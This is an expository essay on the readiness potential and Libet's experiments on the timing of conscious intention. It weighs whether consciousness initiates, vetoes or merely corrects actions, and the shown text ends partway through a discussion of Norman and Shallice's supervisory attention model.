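# Whether consciousness corrects decisions already made, and what the readiness potential shows

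## The question, the measurements and the terms

People usually assume that they first become aware of wanting to do something and then do it. In the 1960s neuroscientists found brain activity that begins a second or more before a voluntary movement, and in the 1980s they began to compare its timing with when people report wanting to move. The brain activity came several hundred milliseconds earlier. Some researchers concluded that awareness has no part in starting such acts. Some also proposed that awareness arrives after the decision and serves to check it, so that the person can cancel the act, adjust it or do better next time. Much of the dispute is about one electrical signal, the readiness potential. This is a slow negative drift in scalp voltage that appears before self-initiated movements, meaning movements whose timing is not set by an outside cue.

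### Three separate claims

A driver brakes for a child who has run out between parked cars, and says afterwards that her foot was on the pedal before she noticed the child. If she is right, her awareness came after she had started to brake. It may still have made her press harder, or drive more slowly past the next row of parked cars, but she might have done all of that without noticing anything. There are therefore three separate claims: that awareness is late, that it has no effect, and that it corrects errors. The first is about timing, but the other two are about causes, which timing measurements alone cannot establish.

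Reports on braking experiments can easily confuse brain activity that precedes a movement with awareness of the intention to move. *Put the brakes on using your brain power* (2011) reports that German researchers used drivers' brain signals to detect a coming brake response 130 milliseconds before the pedal showed it, equivalent to 3.66 metres at 100 km/h. Scientific American's *130 Milliseconds* describes the same figure as the time between intending to brake and braking. But the electrodes pick up activity that precedes a foot movement, not the time at which the driver becomes aware of intending to brake. The interval could be the same whether the driver knew what she was doing or found out afterwards.

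Even a clear case of late awareness does not show that awareness never causes action. For example, a hand that touches a hot stove can pull back before the pain arrives. *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes such cases to show only that pain is not necessary for a withdrawal, which leaves open that pain may cause some withdrawals.

Epiphenomenalism is the most general form of the claim that consciousness has no effect. It holds that brain events cause experiences, but experiences cause nothing physical. Thomas Huxley, who held this view, compared the mind in 1874 to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. The main argument for epiphenomenalism doesn't rely on brain recordings. It says that every movement already has a sufficient physical cause in nerves and muscles, so if experiences are not physical, there is nothing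 left for them to cause. Many philosophers instead hold that experiences are brain events and therefore have whatever effects those events have.

Epiphenomenalism also faces the objection that natural selection could not have favoured a trait without effects. Epiphenomenalists reply that selection favoured the brain events, and experience came along with them. A harder objection is that if pain does not cause the words "I am in pain", the speaker would seem to say them with or without the pain, and they would be worthless as testimony. Epiphenomenalists answer that the pain and the words share a cause, so the words still would not occur without the pain. This matters for the experiments because they rely on such testimony to time awareness. The experiments address a narrower claim than epiphenomenalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they bear on whether a felt urge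 causes the movement that follows, and they leave open whether conscious episodes help to cause people's reports of them.

### Four roles for consciousness

Consciousness might start every act, do nothing, or play some role in between. Most positions in the debate give it one of four roles, and each leads to different predictions.

| Role | When awareness has to arrive | What should happen without awareness |
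|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Before the brain commits to the act, or together with it | The act does not start |
| Bystander | At any time | Behaviour stays exactly the same |
| Veto | After preparation begins, and before the point of no return, the last moment for stopping the movement | Acts that the person would have cancelled go ahead |
| Late corrector | After the first commitment, possibly after the movement itself | The act starts as usual, but mistakes go unrepaired or come back |

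Late awareness counts only against the view that consciousness initiates actions. It is equally consistent with consciousness correcting decisions already made and with consciousness merely observing them. Behavioural evidence is needed to distinguish these two views.

In *Experiments Into Readiness for Action*, Lüder Deecke, one of the two discoverers of the readiness potential, writes that consciousness comes on after the decision so that the person can change or veto the movement and learn from its success. The British psychologist Jeffrey Gray held a related view, summarised in Closer To Truth's *Gray's Brain-Built World-Model*, that conscious experience forms too slowly to direct most immediate behaviour but is useful for detecting errors late. Neither view follows from the readiness potential, because a signal that precedes awareness is not evidence of what awareness does afterwards.

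### What a correcting layer has to do

"Correction" is a loose word, and almost any late event in the brain could pass for it. An error-correcting layer, in a stricter sense, is a process that follows a fast decision, checks it against a standard, and changes this action or a later one. For consciousness to be such a layer, four conditions have to hold:

1. Awareness follows the first commitment to the act.
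2. A comparison takes place between the act, or its result, and some standard, such as a goal, a rule or a prediction.
3. The outcome of the comparison changes this action or a later one.
4. The change needs awareness itself, and would not come about through a process that merely accompanies awareness.

The conditions of comparison and change are easy to meet. The cruise control in the driver's car compares the speed with a set value and adjusts the throttle, apparently without any experience. The need for awareness is harder to establish. Suppose that one brain event causes both the awareness of an error and its correction. Then correction will follow awareness every time, and without the awareness there would have been no correction. But the awareness would not cause the correction, just as a falling barometer does not cause the storm that follows it.

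When two effects have an ordinary common cause, an experiment can change one effect and see whether the other changes too. Parent mice with long tails have long-tailed young, but if someone cuts the parents' tails, the young still grow long tails, which shows that the genes are responsible. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, who used this example in 2007, argued that no such experiment is possible for experience, because if a brain state realizes an experience, nobody can remove the experience and leave the brain state as it was. The condition therefore has to be interpreted in a way that an experiment can meet. Researchers can look for errors that are alike except that people notice some and miss others, and check whether people correct the ones they miss. If they do, awareness was not necessary for the correction. If people correct only the errors they notice, awareness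 may be the cause, but so may whatever made those errors easier to notice.

It also matters when the correction happens. Before the movement, the driver may be about to brake for a plastic bag but keep her foot off the pedal. During it, she may ease off or press harder as the car slows. Afterward, she may learn from it and take the street more slowly the next day. To cancel a movement, awareness, comparison and stopping must all fit into the short time before the muscles act. Adjustment can continue for as long as the movement lasts, and learning has hardly any deadline. Awareness that comes too late to stop a key press could therefore still contribute to learning, so evidence that people learn from the errors they notice doesn't show that they can consciously veto a movement.

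### How Kornhuber and Deecke found the readiness potential

Most of the timing evidence comes from two kinds of recording. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp, which reflect the summed activity of many neurons. Electromyography (EMG) measures the electrical activity of a muscle, and the onset of that activity usually serves as time zero. Studies that use the button press as time zero get longer intervals, because the muscle becomes active before the finger has pushed the button down.

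Kornhuber and Deecke (1989), in *Readiness for Movement*, traced their discovery to a lunch in Freiburg in the spring of 1964. Hans Helmut Kornhuber was chief physician at the neurological clinic there, and Deecke was his doctoral student. Both were tired of research that treated the brain as purely reactive. When a brain responds to a flash or a click, the experimenter knows when the stimulus came and can align many recordings to that moment and average them, so that the small response stands out from the background. But the experimenter doesn't know in advance when a person will make a voluntary movement, and by the time the muscle shows it, the EEG of interest has already passed.

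To average the EEG that preceded each movement, Kornhuber stored EEG and EMG together on magnetic tape and played the tape backwards, so that the movement came first and could trigger the averaging. The recorder could not play in reverse, so he and Deecke took the reels off and turned them round.

Kornhuber and Deecke asked people to flex a finger abruptly, at irregular intervals and of their own accord. According to the review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, participants had to wait 15 to 25 seconds between movements. Libet (1999) later counted such time limits as a constraint on freedom of action and dropped them. In 94 experiments with 12 healthy people, Kornhuber and Deecke found a slow negative drift of 10 to 15 millionths of a volt that began up to a second and a half before the movement. It spread over both sides of the head and was strongest over the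 side opposite the moving hand. It was larger when people were engaged in the task and smaller when they were indifferent. As a control, the experimenter moved the participant's finger by pulling a string that ran over a pulley. No drift preceded these passive movements. Kornhuber and Deecke published a first report in 1964 and the full paper in 1965, and named the signal the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential.

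Computers have replaced the reels, but back-averaging still works in the same way. For patients recovering from a stroke, *Supplementary Motor Complex and Disturbed Motor Control* gives a typical procedure:

1. Record EEG and EMG while the person makes 80 to 100 brisk finger movements with each hand, without counting or keeping a rhythm.
2. Find the onset of muscle activity in each movement and call it time zero.
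3. Cut out the EEG from two seconds before that point to one second after it, and keep at least 50 stretches free of blinks and other disturbances.
4. Average them, moment by moment.
5. Take the mean voltage between 2.0 and 1.5 seconds before the movement as the zero level.

The averaging is necessary because the signal is about ten times weaker than the noise around it (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021, *What Is the Readiness Potential?*). Each recording can be written as a signal plus noise, x(t) = s(t) + n(t). If the noise is unrelated to the moment of movement, averaging N recordings leaves s(t) unchanged and divides the noise by √N. Averaging 100 movements therefore reduces the noise to the size of the signal, and averaging 400 reduces it to half that. Two of the first published curves averaged 400 and 512 movements.

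Researchers measure the later part of the build-up with the lateralized readiness potential, the difference in voltage between electrodes over the motor cortex opposite the moving hand and electrodes over the motor cortex on the same side as the hand. It emerges roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds before the movement and is more closely tied to carrying out the movement than the earlier build-up is.

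### What the average leaves out

Kornhuber and Deecke interpreted the readiness potential as a sign of "planning, preparation, and initiation of volitional acts", and for decades most researchers agreed. The method cannot establish this, because it averages only stretches of EEG that end in a movement. With a movement every 15 to 25 seconds and a two-second window before each, the analysis leaves out about nine tenths of the recording. It would miss any similar drifts that occur there without leading to a movement.

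Suppose we have 1,000 two-second stretches of EEG, of which 100 end in a movement, and all 100 contain the drift. If none of the other 900 contains it, a movement follows every drift, but if 300 of them do, a movement follows only one drift in four. The average voltage before the 100 movements is the same in both cases. It shows what typically precedes a movement, but anyone claiming that the brain has already decided needs to know how likely a movement is given the voltage.

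Selection can also distort the average itself. If people tend to move when background activity is drifting negative, the noise is related to the moment of movement and no longer cancels out. Later accounts of the readiness potential as accumulated noise start from this possibility. A smooth average also doesn't imply a smooth build-up on any single occasion, because abrupt drops at a different moment in each trial would average into the same gentle slope. Schurger and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether single trials contain gradual build-ups or abrupt drops. They add that if the slope is curved, there is no principled point at which it begins. This is a difficulty for any argument that starts from the potential's onset.

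The string-and-pulley control shows that the drift belongs to movements people make themselves, but because the experimenter chose when to pull, it does not test whether drifts also occur without a movement following. A better comparison needs periods in which a person could be about to act but does not. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues had 15 people look at pictures that changed either when they pressed a key or automatically after a similar wait. Pattern-recognition software could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart only from about 100 milliseconds before the key press. This counts against an early decision, though not decisively. Reviewers of the study noted that such a small sample could miss weak early differences, and that the study compared moving with not moving rather than intending with not intending.

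### Urges, intentions and decisions

Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023), in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, distinguish mental states that the timing experiments tend to mix. Wanting to do something, or feeling an urge to, means being inclined to do it. A person can have several such inclinations at once, such as wanting to go to a party in San Diego and another in San Francisco at the same hour. An intention settles what the person will do, and a decision is the act of forming that intention. People often have urges that they intend not to act on. A distal intention concerns later action, such as phoning a friend tomorrow, and a proximal intention concerns action now. Nearly all the timing experiments study proximal intentions.

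In a 2021 meta-analysis that Triggiani and colleagues discuss, the reported wish to move came 28 milliseconds earlier, relative to the reported movement, when the instructions used the word "urge" instead of "intention". Researchers also define intention differently. Some count only conscious states as intentions, so for them an intention cannot exist before the person is aware of it. Others accept that a driver who signals a left turn out of habit intends to do so without being conscious of it. Under this second definition, an intention forms at one time and the person becomes aware of it at another, and the interval between the two is the quantity to measure.

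Only one end of that gap could be recorded directly. EEG and EMG register voltages, and showing that a particular voltage pattern marks awareness requires asking people when they are aware. Triggiani and colleagues therefore distinguish the moment a person becomes conscious of an intention from the time the person reports for it, and both from the moment of making the report. Their timeline omits the moment of awareness because it is unknown. People report from memory after moving, so they may forget a brief early awareness, and later events may shift the time they give. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet and colleagues (1983) asked people to recall where a revolving spot had been when they first wanted to move. With this limit in mind, they wrote that the brain begins to prepare the act "before there is any reportable subjective awareness" of a decision.

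## Libet's measurements of when awareness arrives, 1964 to 1985

### Half a second of stimulation

Benjamin Libet, a neurophysiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, spent some two decades studying the timing of touch sensations before he studied the timing of intentions. He stimulated the brains of neurosurgical patients who were awake and could tell him what they felt. Closer To Truth's *Libet's Mind Time* summarises the main result, which Libet's group began to publish in 1964. The group sent trains of weak electrical pulses to the somatosensory cortex, the strip of cortex that receives signals from the skin. At the weakest strength that could produce a sensation, patients felt nothing unless the pulses continued for about half a second.

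Libet concluded that suitable brain activity must last a minimum time to produce a sensation, and that briefer activity stays unconscious, though the brain can still use it. In a 1991 experiment, his group worked with patients who had electrodes in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain for touch signals, as treatment for pain. The researchers stimulated the thalamus for up to 750 milliseconds during one of two intervals, and the patients had to choose which interval it was. They did better than chance even when the stimulation was so brief that they reported feeling nothing. They needed about 400 milliseconds more stimulation to feel it as well as detect it.

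But a touch on the hand does not seem to come half a second late. To explain this, Libet and his colleagues proposed in 1979 that the brain refers the experience back in time. A touch produces a sharp, local response in the cortex within tens of milliseconds. On their account, the sensation takes up to half a second to develop, and the brain then dates it to that first response. Pulses delivered directly to the cortex produce no such response, so they should seem to come later than a touch on the skin, and the patients' judgements of which came first agreed with this. Pulses to the medial lemniscus, the tract that carries touch signals up to the thalamus, do produce the early response. Like pulses to the cortex, they have to last a while before a person feels them, yet Libet and colleagues report that patients judged a 200-millisecond train there to come within a few tens of milliseconds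 of a brief pulse on the skin.

The psychologist Gilberto Gomes objected in 1998 that Libet had measured how long the stimulation must last, not how long awareness takes to follow a touch. Weak pulses may need half a second to build up to a brain response that an ordinary touch triggers almost at once, and stronger pulses do need less time. If Gomes is right, people may feel a touch well within half a second, and the brain would not need to date the feeling back to the moment of the touch. Susan Pockett reinterpreted the data similarly. The half-second figure comes from weak, artificial stimulation in a small number of patients, so applying it to ordinary perception requires an extra assumption.

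### Whether awareness has a moment

Gomes and Pockett disputed how late the sensation becomes conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne questioned whether there is an exact moment when it does. *Time and the Observer*, their 1992 paper, describes a picture they called the Cartesian Theater, in which everything comes together at a place in the brain and appears before the mind, and we experience things in the order they arrive there. Their alternative, the Multiple Drafts model, has no such place. The brain registers the features of an event in different places and at different times. Each of these brain events has a definite time, but none of them marks the moment when the feature becomes conscious.

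On Dennett and Kinsbourne's view, the time an event seems to happen is part of what the brain judges, and the brain can make that judgement later than the time it assigns to the event. Similarly, a note written at noon can record that a bell rang at eleven without the sound being sent back in time. Libet would have agreed that felt order and neural order can differ, since that was his own finding. He differed from Dennett and Kinsbourne in assuming that the experience itself begins at a particular moment, half a second after the touch.

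The objection matters for the experiments on intention because the intervals are so short. When a rumour spreads through a town, it can be true that nobody knew on Monday and everybody knew by Friday, but there is no exact minute in between when the town found out. If awareness spreads through the brain in a similar way, there may be no exact answer to whether someone became aware of an intention 350 milliseconds after the brain began to prepare. Dennett and Kinsbourne add in *Escape from the Cartesian Theater* (1992), a reply to their commentators, that even people who explicitly reject the idea of a deep centre are often drawn to it. Their objection does not apply to the reports themselves, because people do give a time for their wish to move, and it is fair to ask what that time measures and how it compares with the EEG.

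### The revolving spot

Libet wanted to know whether the conscious wish to move begins as early as the readiness potential. He recalled in *Do We Have Free Will?* that timing such a wish had at first seemed impossible. Then it occurred to him that people could read the time off a very fast clock.

Six right-handed college students took part in the experiment that Libet and his colleagues published in 1983. One student's recordings were too poor for much use, which left five. Each came for six to eight half-day sessions, usually a week apart, after at least one training session.

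At the start of a trial the student leaned back in a lounge chair about two metres from a small round screen. When a tone sounded, she was to relax and fix her eyes on the centre. One to three seconds later a spot of light began moving clockwise round the edge from the twelve o'clock position, completing a turn every 2.56 seconds. The rim had the sixty marks of an ordinary clock, so each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds. She let the spot complete one turn and then, whenever she felt like it, abruptly flexed the fingers or wrist of her right hand. In most sessions she was also asked to let the urge come by itself, without planning when to act. If she blinked, she had to wait for another full turn, so that the need to blink would not determine when she moved.

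The onset of muscle activity in the forearm again served as time zero. The spot kept moving for a random 500 to 800 milliseconds afterward, so the student could not infer the time of the movement from where the spot stopped. Within a few seconds, she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

She did this in one of two ways, which alternated from session to session. In the "absolute" mode she read the remembered position off the dial. In the "order" mode the spot jumped to a stopping place at the end of the trial, and she said only whether her awareness had come before that position, after it or together with it. A series had 40 trials and 40 stopping places, 15 milliseconds apart. Someone whose awareness always came at the same moment would answer "awareness first" for every stopping place later than that moment. The number of such answers, multiplied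 by 15, therefore gives the distance from the latest stopping place back to the awareness. An answer of "together" counts as half, and the formula takes off half a point because the true moment lies between two stopping places. In one series the latest stopping place was 200 milliseconds after muscle onset. The student answered "awareness first" 19 times and "together" 8 times, and one missing answer counted as half a point:

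W = 200 − 15 × (19 + 8/2 + 1/2 − 1/2) = −145 milliseconds

The minus sign means before muscle onset. The two modes gave similar results, which counts against the idea that W times are a product of one way of asking.

Libet and colleagues ran three kinds of series, and the students timed only one kind of event in each. In W series they reported when they first became aware of wanting to move, and in M series when they became aware of actually moving. In S series they did not move, but reported when they felt a barely perceptible electrical pulse that the operator gave them on the back of the hand at an unpredictable moment. The experimenters knew the right answer only in the S series, so it served as a check on how well people could read this clock.

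After a series, the experimenters asked whether any movement had come as a surprise, with no wish to move beforehand. Three of the five students said that some had, usually only a few out of 40. Libet and colleagues found this reassuring because it suggested that the instructions had not led people to invent a wish for every movement. If the students were right, some of their voluntary movements started without a conscious wish, which would count against the view that consciousness has to initiate an act.

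### The averages

Across all series, W averaged −204 milliseconds, M −86 and S −47. On average, the five students placed their wish to move about a fifth of a second before the muscle became active, and they placed the skin pulse slightly earlier than it actually came.

Libet and colleagues recorded the EEG, in most cases at the top of the head, and averaged the 40 trials of each series into one curve. They sorted the 37 curves into three types by their shape and by whether the student remembered any planning. To measure the onset, one investigator judged by eye where the main negative shift began, and a second checked this independently. The team also calculated a second measure of onset, the point after which 90 per cent of the area under the curve lay.

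| Type of readiness potential | Planning reported | Series | Mean W (ms) | Onset by eye (ms) | Onset by area (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Before some of the movements | 12 | −233 | −1025 | −784 |
| II | None | 20 | −192 | −535 | −527 |
| III | None | 5 | −183 | −270 | −517 |

Libet relied most on type II, because the students described all of those movements as spontaneous. The onset by eye minus W gives

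−535 − (−192) = −343 milliseconds,

so the brain activity began about a third of a second before the reported wish. The correction for S assumes that people misjudge the time of a wish by as much as they misjudge the time of a skin pulse. They placed the pulse 47 milliseconds too early, so the wish should move 47 milliseconds later, to −192 + 47 = −145. The gap then grows to

−535 − (−145) = −390 milliseconds.

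The gap is 366 milliseconds if we use only the 14 type II series from sessions that included an S series and correct each by its own value. Libet later rounded these figures to an onset at 550 milliseconds, a wish at 200 (150 after correction) and a gap of 350 to 400. In his 1999 article, he wrote that the order held in all nine subjects, but the 1983 data come from five.

### Details that fit less well

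The average gap depends on how one defines the onset. In the five type III series, the readiness potential began an average of 87 milliseconds before W when judged by eye and 334 milliseconds before W by the area measure. The difference comes from a low, irregular negativity that preceded the main shift. Libet and colleagues saw no reason to exclude this negativity from the readiness potential. In one type III series the gap by eye was 17 milliseconds, and in 17 of the 40 individual reports the wish came before the onset of the averaged signal. That series was exceptional, since in 26 of the 36 series examined, no reported wish came before the onset.

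Judging an onset by eye is also harder in a noisy curve, and averaging 40 trials reduces the noise only about sixfold.

The S series was less reassuring for individuals than for the group. One student, B.D., placed the skin pulse 83 milliseconds too late on average. Another, G.L., placed it between 120 and 217 milliseconds too early in the first four sessions. Two people reading the same clock therefore differed by at least 200 milliseconds. In most cases the correction widens the gap between the onset of brain activity and the wish, but for B.D. it narrows it. In his first session the reported wish came at −225 milliseconds, and the correction moved it to −360. Measured by eye, the onset was at −400, 40 milliseconds before the wish. Measured by area, it was at −295, 65 milliseconds after the wish. His second session had a similar reversal, of 33 milliseconds. These two sessions out of many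 do not overturn the average, but they show that the order of events can depend on the choice of measure when the gap is small.

The M reports were also odd, because on average the students placed their awareness of actually moving 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active, or about 40 milliseconds before it after the correction for S. Libet and colleagues suggested that people sense the command to move as it leaves the brain, before any feeling comes back from the limb. A component of the EEG that begins about 50 milliseconds before muscle onset is consistent with this. But the result also shows that the students did not take "actually moving" to mean the muscle activity that the EMG recorded, and nobody can check whether "wanting" was any better defined. The 118-millisecond difference between W and M is more reliable, because any error that affects both reports equally cancels out.

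W also varied with the order of the series in a session. It averaged −240 milliseconds when the M series came first and −191 when the W series did. With ten sessions in each group, the difference was on the edge of statistical significance (P = 0.076, two-sided). Libet and colleagues called a shift of about 50 milliseconds relatively unimportant beside the gap of several hundred. They were right about the order of events, but the shift matters more for the time left after W, in which Libet later placed the veto.

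Averaging creates a further difficulty. Suppose the signal starts 600 milliseconds before the movement in half of the trials and 200 before it in the other half. The averaged curve starts to rise at 600, even though in half of the trials the signal started no earlier than a wish at 200. Libet and colleagues answered that a few unusually early trials could not explain type II curves, which rise abruptly. They added that some series should lack such trials and would then show the wish before the signal, but none of the 37 did. These answers are stronger against a few early trials than against a wide spread of onsets in every series. To settle the matter, they would have needed the onset in each trial, which the noise hid.

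### Libet's inference

Libet's argument from these measurements has four premises:

1. The onset of the readiness potential marks the start of the brain process that produces the movement.
2. W marks the moment at which the person first becomes aware of intending that movement.
3. The onset comes several hundred milliseconds before W.
4. Nothing can start a process that is already under way.

It follows that the conscious intention does not start the process, and that the brain starts it unconsciously.

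The third premise describes what Libet and colleagues found, since the averaged onset preceded the uncorrected mean W in all 37 series. The fourth is hard to deny. The argument depends mainly on the first two premises, which are interpretations of the measurements.

Libet and colleagues anticipated several doubts about the second premise. One was that people might accurately time only the end of a wish. They replied that they had asked for its earliest appearance and that nobody had trouble with this. In experiments on touch, people judge the beginning of a stimulus more consistently than its end. Another doubt was that the feeling of moving might draw the reported time of the wish towards the movement. They pointed out that practice with the M series had, if anything, made W earlier. A third was that the wish might have an early phase that leaves no memory. They could not exclude this, but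 they knew of no evidence for it. These replies make the reports more credible but do not show that they are accurate to a tenth of a second. Experimenters began testing the accuracy of W more directly in 1999.

The first premise requires the early part of the signal to belong to the production of this particular movement. Libet and colleagues considered the alternative that neural activity wanders at random and the brain "decides" only when the activity reaches a threshold. The threshold might then coincide with W, which would remove the gap between brain and awareness. They answered that something must still bias the random activity when the averaged signal begins, so the process would have two stages, the first of them unconscious. This assumes that a rise in the average needs its own cause, but the rise could come from averaging only the stretches of activity that end in a movement. The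 central dispute about the readiness potential after 2010 was over this possibility.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "'decides' to initiate or, at the least, prepare to initiate the act", which combines a stronger claim with a weaker one. If the early signal reflects only preparation, the conscious wish could still coincide with the decision or come before it. The experiment gives some support to unconscious preparation, but Libet and colleagues, like Kornhuber and Deecke, recorded only trials that ended in a movement, so their results cannot separate preparation from decision.

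### The proposal of a veto

The 1983 paper mentioned that a person might consciously cancel an act after the brain had begun to prepare it, and in 1985 Libet made this veto his main proposal. He argued that consciousness cannot start a spontaneous act but can decide whether the act goes ahead. In *Do We Have Free Will?* he described initiatives "bubbling up" in the brain, with the conscious will selecting which ones may proceed.

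With the correction for S, the wish appears about 150 milliseconds before muscle onset. In the last 50 milliseconds, the motor cortex is already activating the nerve cells of the spinal cord, and Libet thought that the rest of the brain could no longer stop the movement. That leaves about 100 milliseconds to become aware of the urge, reject it and cancel the movement. The order of the series shifted W by half that interval, so if the reported time of the wish is too early by the same amount, only about 50 milliseconds remain.

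Libet offered as evidence his subjects' reports that they had sometimes felt an urge to move, suppressed it and waited for another. But the computer needed muscle activity to trigger the recording, and a suppressed movement produces none, so it remained unknown whether a readiness potential had preceded those urges.

A separate experiment in 1983 avoided the problem by fixing the time in advance. People prepared to move when the spot reached a set position, then cancelled the movement 100 to 200 milliseconds before it got there. A large readiness potential came before the cancellation. Libet took this to mean that they had been preparing to act, but they knew from the start that they would cancel, so it is doubtful that they ever intended to move. And because the time was fixed, the experiment did not test whether people can veto spontaneous urges, as Libet had proposed. It does suggest that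 a readiness potential can occur with no movement after it, which is hard to reconcile with reading the signal as a decision. Experiments in which people had to stop movements they had timed themselves began in 2007.

Libet also considered an alternative to the veto, that every act needs a conscious trigger to go to completion. He thought this unlikely, because people perform habitual movements without a conscious wish they can report. The veto avoids this problem because an act can go ahead without conscious intervention.

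Libet's own work on touch also raises a problem for the idea of a conscious veto. If awareness takes about half a second of brain activity to develop, then so should awareness of deciding to cancel. For a veto at the last possible moment, 50 milliseconds before muscle onset, that activity would have to begin about 550 milliseconds before muscle onset, which is when the readiness potential itself begins. The brain would start to cancel the movement just as it started to prepare it, well before the person was aware of either, so the veto would be no more conscious in origin than the urge.

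The psychologist Max Velmans had suggested that a veto with an unconscious origin would still be the person's own choice. Libet rejected this because, he argued, we don't hold people responsible for what they do unconsciously, as in an epileptic seizure. He proposed instead that the veto is a control function, different in kind from becoming aware of a wish, and that it may not need any unconscious process before it. He allowed that the considerations behind the veto might develop unconsciously without settling the decision itself. Libet wrote that no theory of mind and brain, and no experiment, ruled out such a veto.

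This exempts the veto from a rule that Libet applied to the urge, and the only ground for the exemption is that nobody has refuted it. His wider views help explain it. Libet held that experience is not physical and can act on the brain, and in 1994 he had proposed a "conscious mental field" through which it might do so. Someone who thinks that experience is a brain process has no reason to expect one kind of conscious decision to arise without preparation, but can still accept that a veto may come late and change what happens. The 1983 experiments did not address whether awareness is what makes such a veto effective.

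### What the students wanted, and what they had agreed to

In the W series, Libet and colleagues asked the students to report when they were first aware of "wanting" to move. They also described this experience to the students as an urge, an intention or a decision, and most of the students settled on "wanting" or "urge". Triggiani and colleagues distinguish between these states. If W is the time of an urge, the experiment shows at most that brain activity precedes an urge, which is unsurprising because people rarely choose when to feel one. The decision to act on the urge may come later, and may be conscious.

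Libet and colleagues could reply that the students could easily distinguish the urge that led to a movement from vaguer thoughts of moving soon and from urges that led to no movement. But if some urges led to no movement, an urge was not yet a decision, which supports the objection. The veto depends on the same point, because a person can only reject what is still undecided. Libet therefore had to describe the early signal either as a sign that the brain has already decided, in which case a veto reverses a decision, or as something that leads only to an urge. The second description makes the veto easier to understand, but it means the data don't establish that "the brain decides first".

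The students had also agreed to the whole procedure before the first trial. They knew that they would flex the right hand, how they would flex it, and that they would do so 40 times in a series. Cheron and Cebolla (2026) restate the objection that follows from this in *The performance of mind*. They argue that the conscious intention to move existed before the readiness potential began, and that only the awareness of exactly when the movement would start came late. The students had even consciously agreed not to plan, because they accepted an instruction to let the urge arise by itself, without consciously producing it.

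Libet answered by separating deliberation from the final intention "to act now". A person may deliberate all day and never act, so deliberation cannot be what starts the act. He pointed to the series in which students had roughly planned when to move. Their reported wish to move still came about 200 milliseconds before the movement, close to the value for spontaneous acts, and the brain activity still preceded the wish. He argued that the sequence may therefore be the same for every voluntary act, however much thought has gone into it.

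The answer holds for timing. The students' agreement was in force throughout the session, so it cannot explain why a hand moved after four seconds rather than six. Something else had to determine that, and this was what Libet's experiment investigated. But the agreement does help explain why the students moved at all, and why they bent a wrist rather than tapped a foot. To that extent, a conscious decision made minutes before any readiness potential influenced the movement. Cheron and Cebolla go further and call the build-up of activity before the movement a "consciously guided process". The order of events establishes neither that claim nor its opposite.

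In 1983 Libet and colleagues limited their conclusion to spontaneous, quickly performed acts. They wrote that their evidence did not exclude conscious initiation where a person first deliberates about whether to act or which action to take. By 1999 Libet had extended the sequence to voluntary acts in general, though he recognised this as an extrapolation. He compared it with Robert Millikan's measurement of the charge on the electron, which was made in one apparatus but holds for electrons everywhere. But electrons all have the same charge, while voluntary acts differ in whether the person has reasons to choose one moment over another. A driver deciding whether to overtake has several such reasons, and a student bending her wrist has none. Libet noted that other researchers had found readiness potentials before people began to speak or write, but none of them had timed the wish to begin.

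## Theories of consciousness as supervisor or late error detector, 1986 to 2005

Libet's veto had about a tenth of a second to work, and he proposed no mechanism for it. Other researchers started by asking how behavior is controlled. If fast unconscious processes run most of it, something slower may still have to handle the cases they get wrong. The psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed a supervisor that intervenes when habits are not enough. Jeffrey Gray proposed that conscious experience reveals errors too late to help with the present act but in time for the next one. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls proposed that conscious thought finds the faulty step in a failed plan.

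### Norman and Shallice's supervisory system

In *Attention to Action*, a 1980 report that became a book chapter in 1986, Norman and Shallice tried to explain how people manage familiar actions without attending to each movement. Their basic unit is the schema, a stored program for an action. Large schemas activate smaller ones. For example, the schema for driving activates those for steering, overtaking and turning, and these activate schemas for braking, signalling and changing gear. An activated schema is ready for use, but it takes control only when its activation exceeds a threshold.

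A schema's activation depends on the larger schema it belongs to, the person's motives and how well the situation matches the conditions for its action. Schemas that need the same muscles or mental resources also inhibit each other, so a small lead in activation grows, and two incompatible actions rarely start together. This competition, which Norman and Shallice called "contention scheduling", needs no deliberate attention.

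Competition between schemas alone gives poor results when a task is new, badly learned or dangerous, when it requires planning, or when the strongest habit is the wrong one. Norman and Shallice therefore added a supervisory attentional system, which monitors what is going on and can raise or lower the activation of particular schemas but cannot select an action directly. Once attention moves elsewhere, the activation values return to normal.

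Suppose a driver turns left at a certain junction every evening to go home, but today she has to go straight on to a pharmacy. The threshold for an action is 10, in invented units. The left turn gets 6 units from the well-practised routine of driving home and 5 from the sight of the junction, a total of 11. Going straight on gets 3 and 5, a total of 8, so without supervision she turns left. If she keeps the pharmacy in mind, attention might add 4 units to going straight on and take 3 from the left turn. The totals are then 12 for going straight on and 8 for the left turn, and she drives to the pharmacy. If she starts thinking about work just before the junction, the totals return to 8 and 11, and she ends up in her own street. She can direct her attention to stopping and turning round only when she realises this. Supervision in this model mostly prevents errors, and it can repair one only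 after something has drawn attention to it.

Some of the evidence came from experiments in which people had to respond to an extra signal while making a movement. They responded more slowly when the signal came at the start or end of the movement than in the middle, which suggests that starting and stopping need more attention than carrying on. In a 1972 study of pianists who played while doing a second task, the most competent player showed no interference. The others had what the experimenters called "moments of emergency", in which they had to recover with techniques they had practised less. These results support the idea of a limited resource that people draw on when routine fails, but they don't show that the resource has to be conscious.

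Norman and Shallice wrote three years before Libet published his measurements of intention, but their model can accommodate the delay he found. Activation can build up for some time before it reaches the threshold, and until then the action is being prepared but has not yet been selected. If the readiness potential reflected this build-up, it could begin before the person felt any wish to move and before the brain had decided anything. Supervision could still cancel the movement by lowering the activation in time, which would give Libet's veto a mechanism. Cancelling is harder after selection, because a selected schema continues until it reaches its goal, lacks something it needs or is actively switched off.

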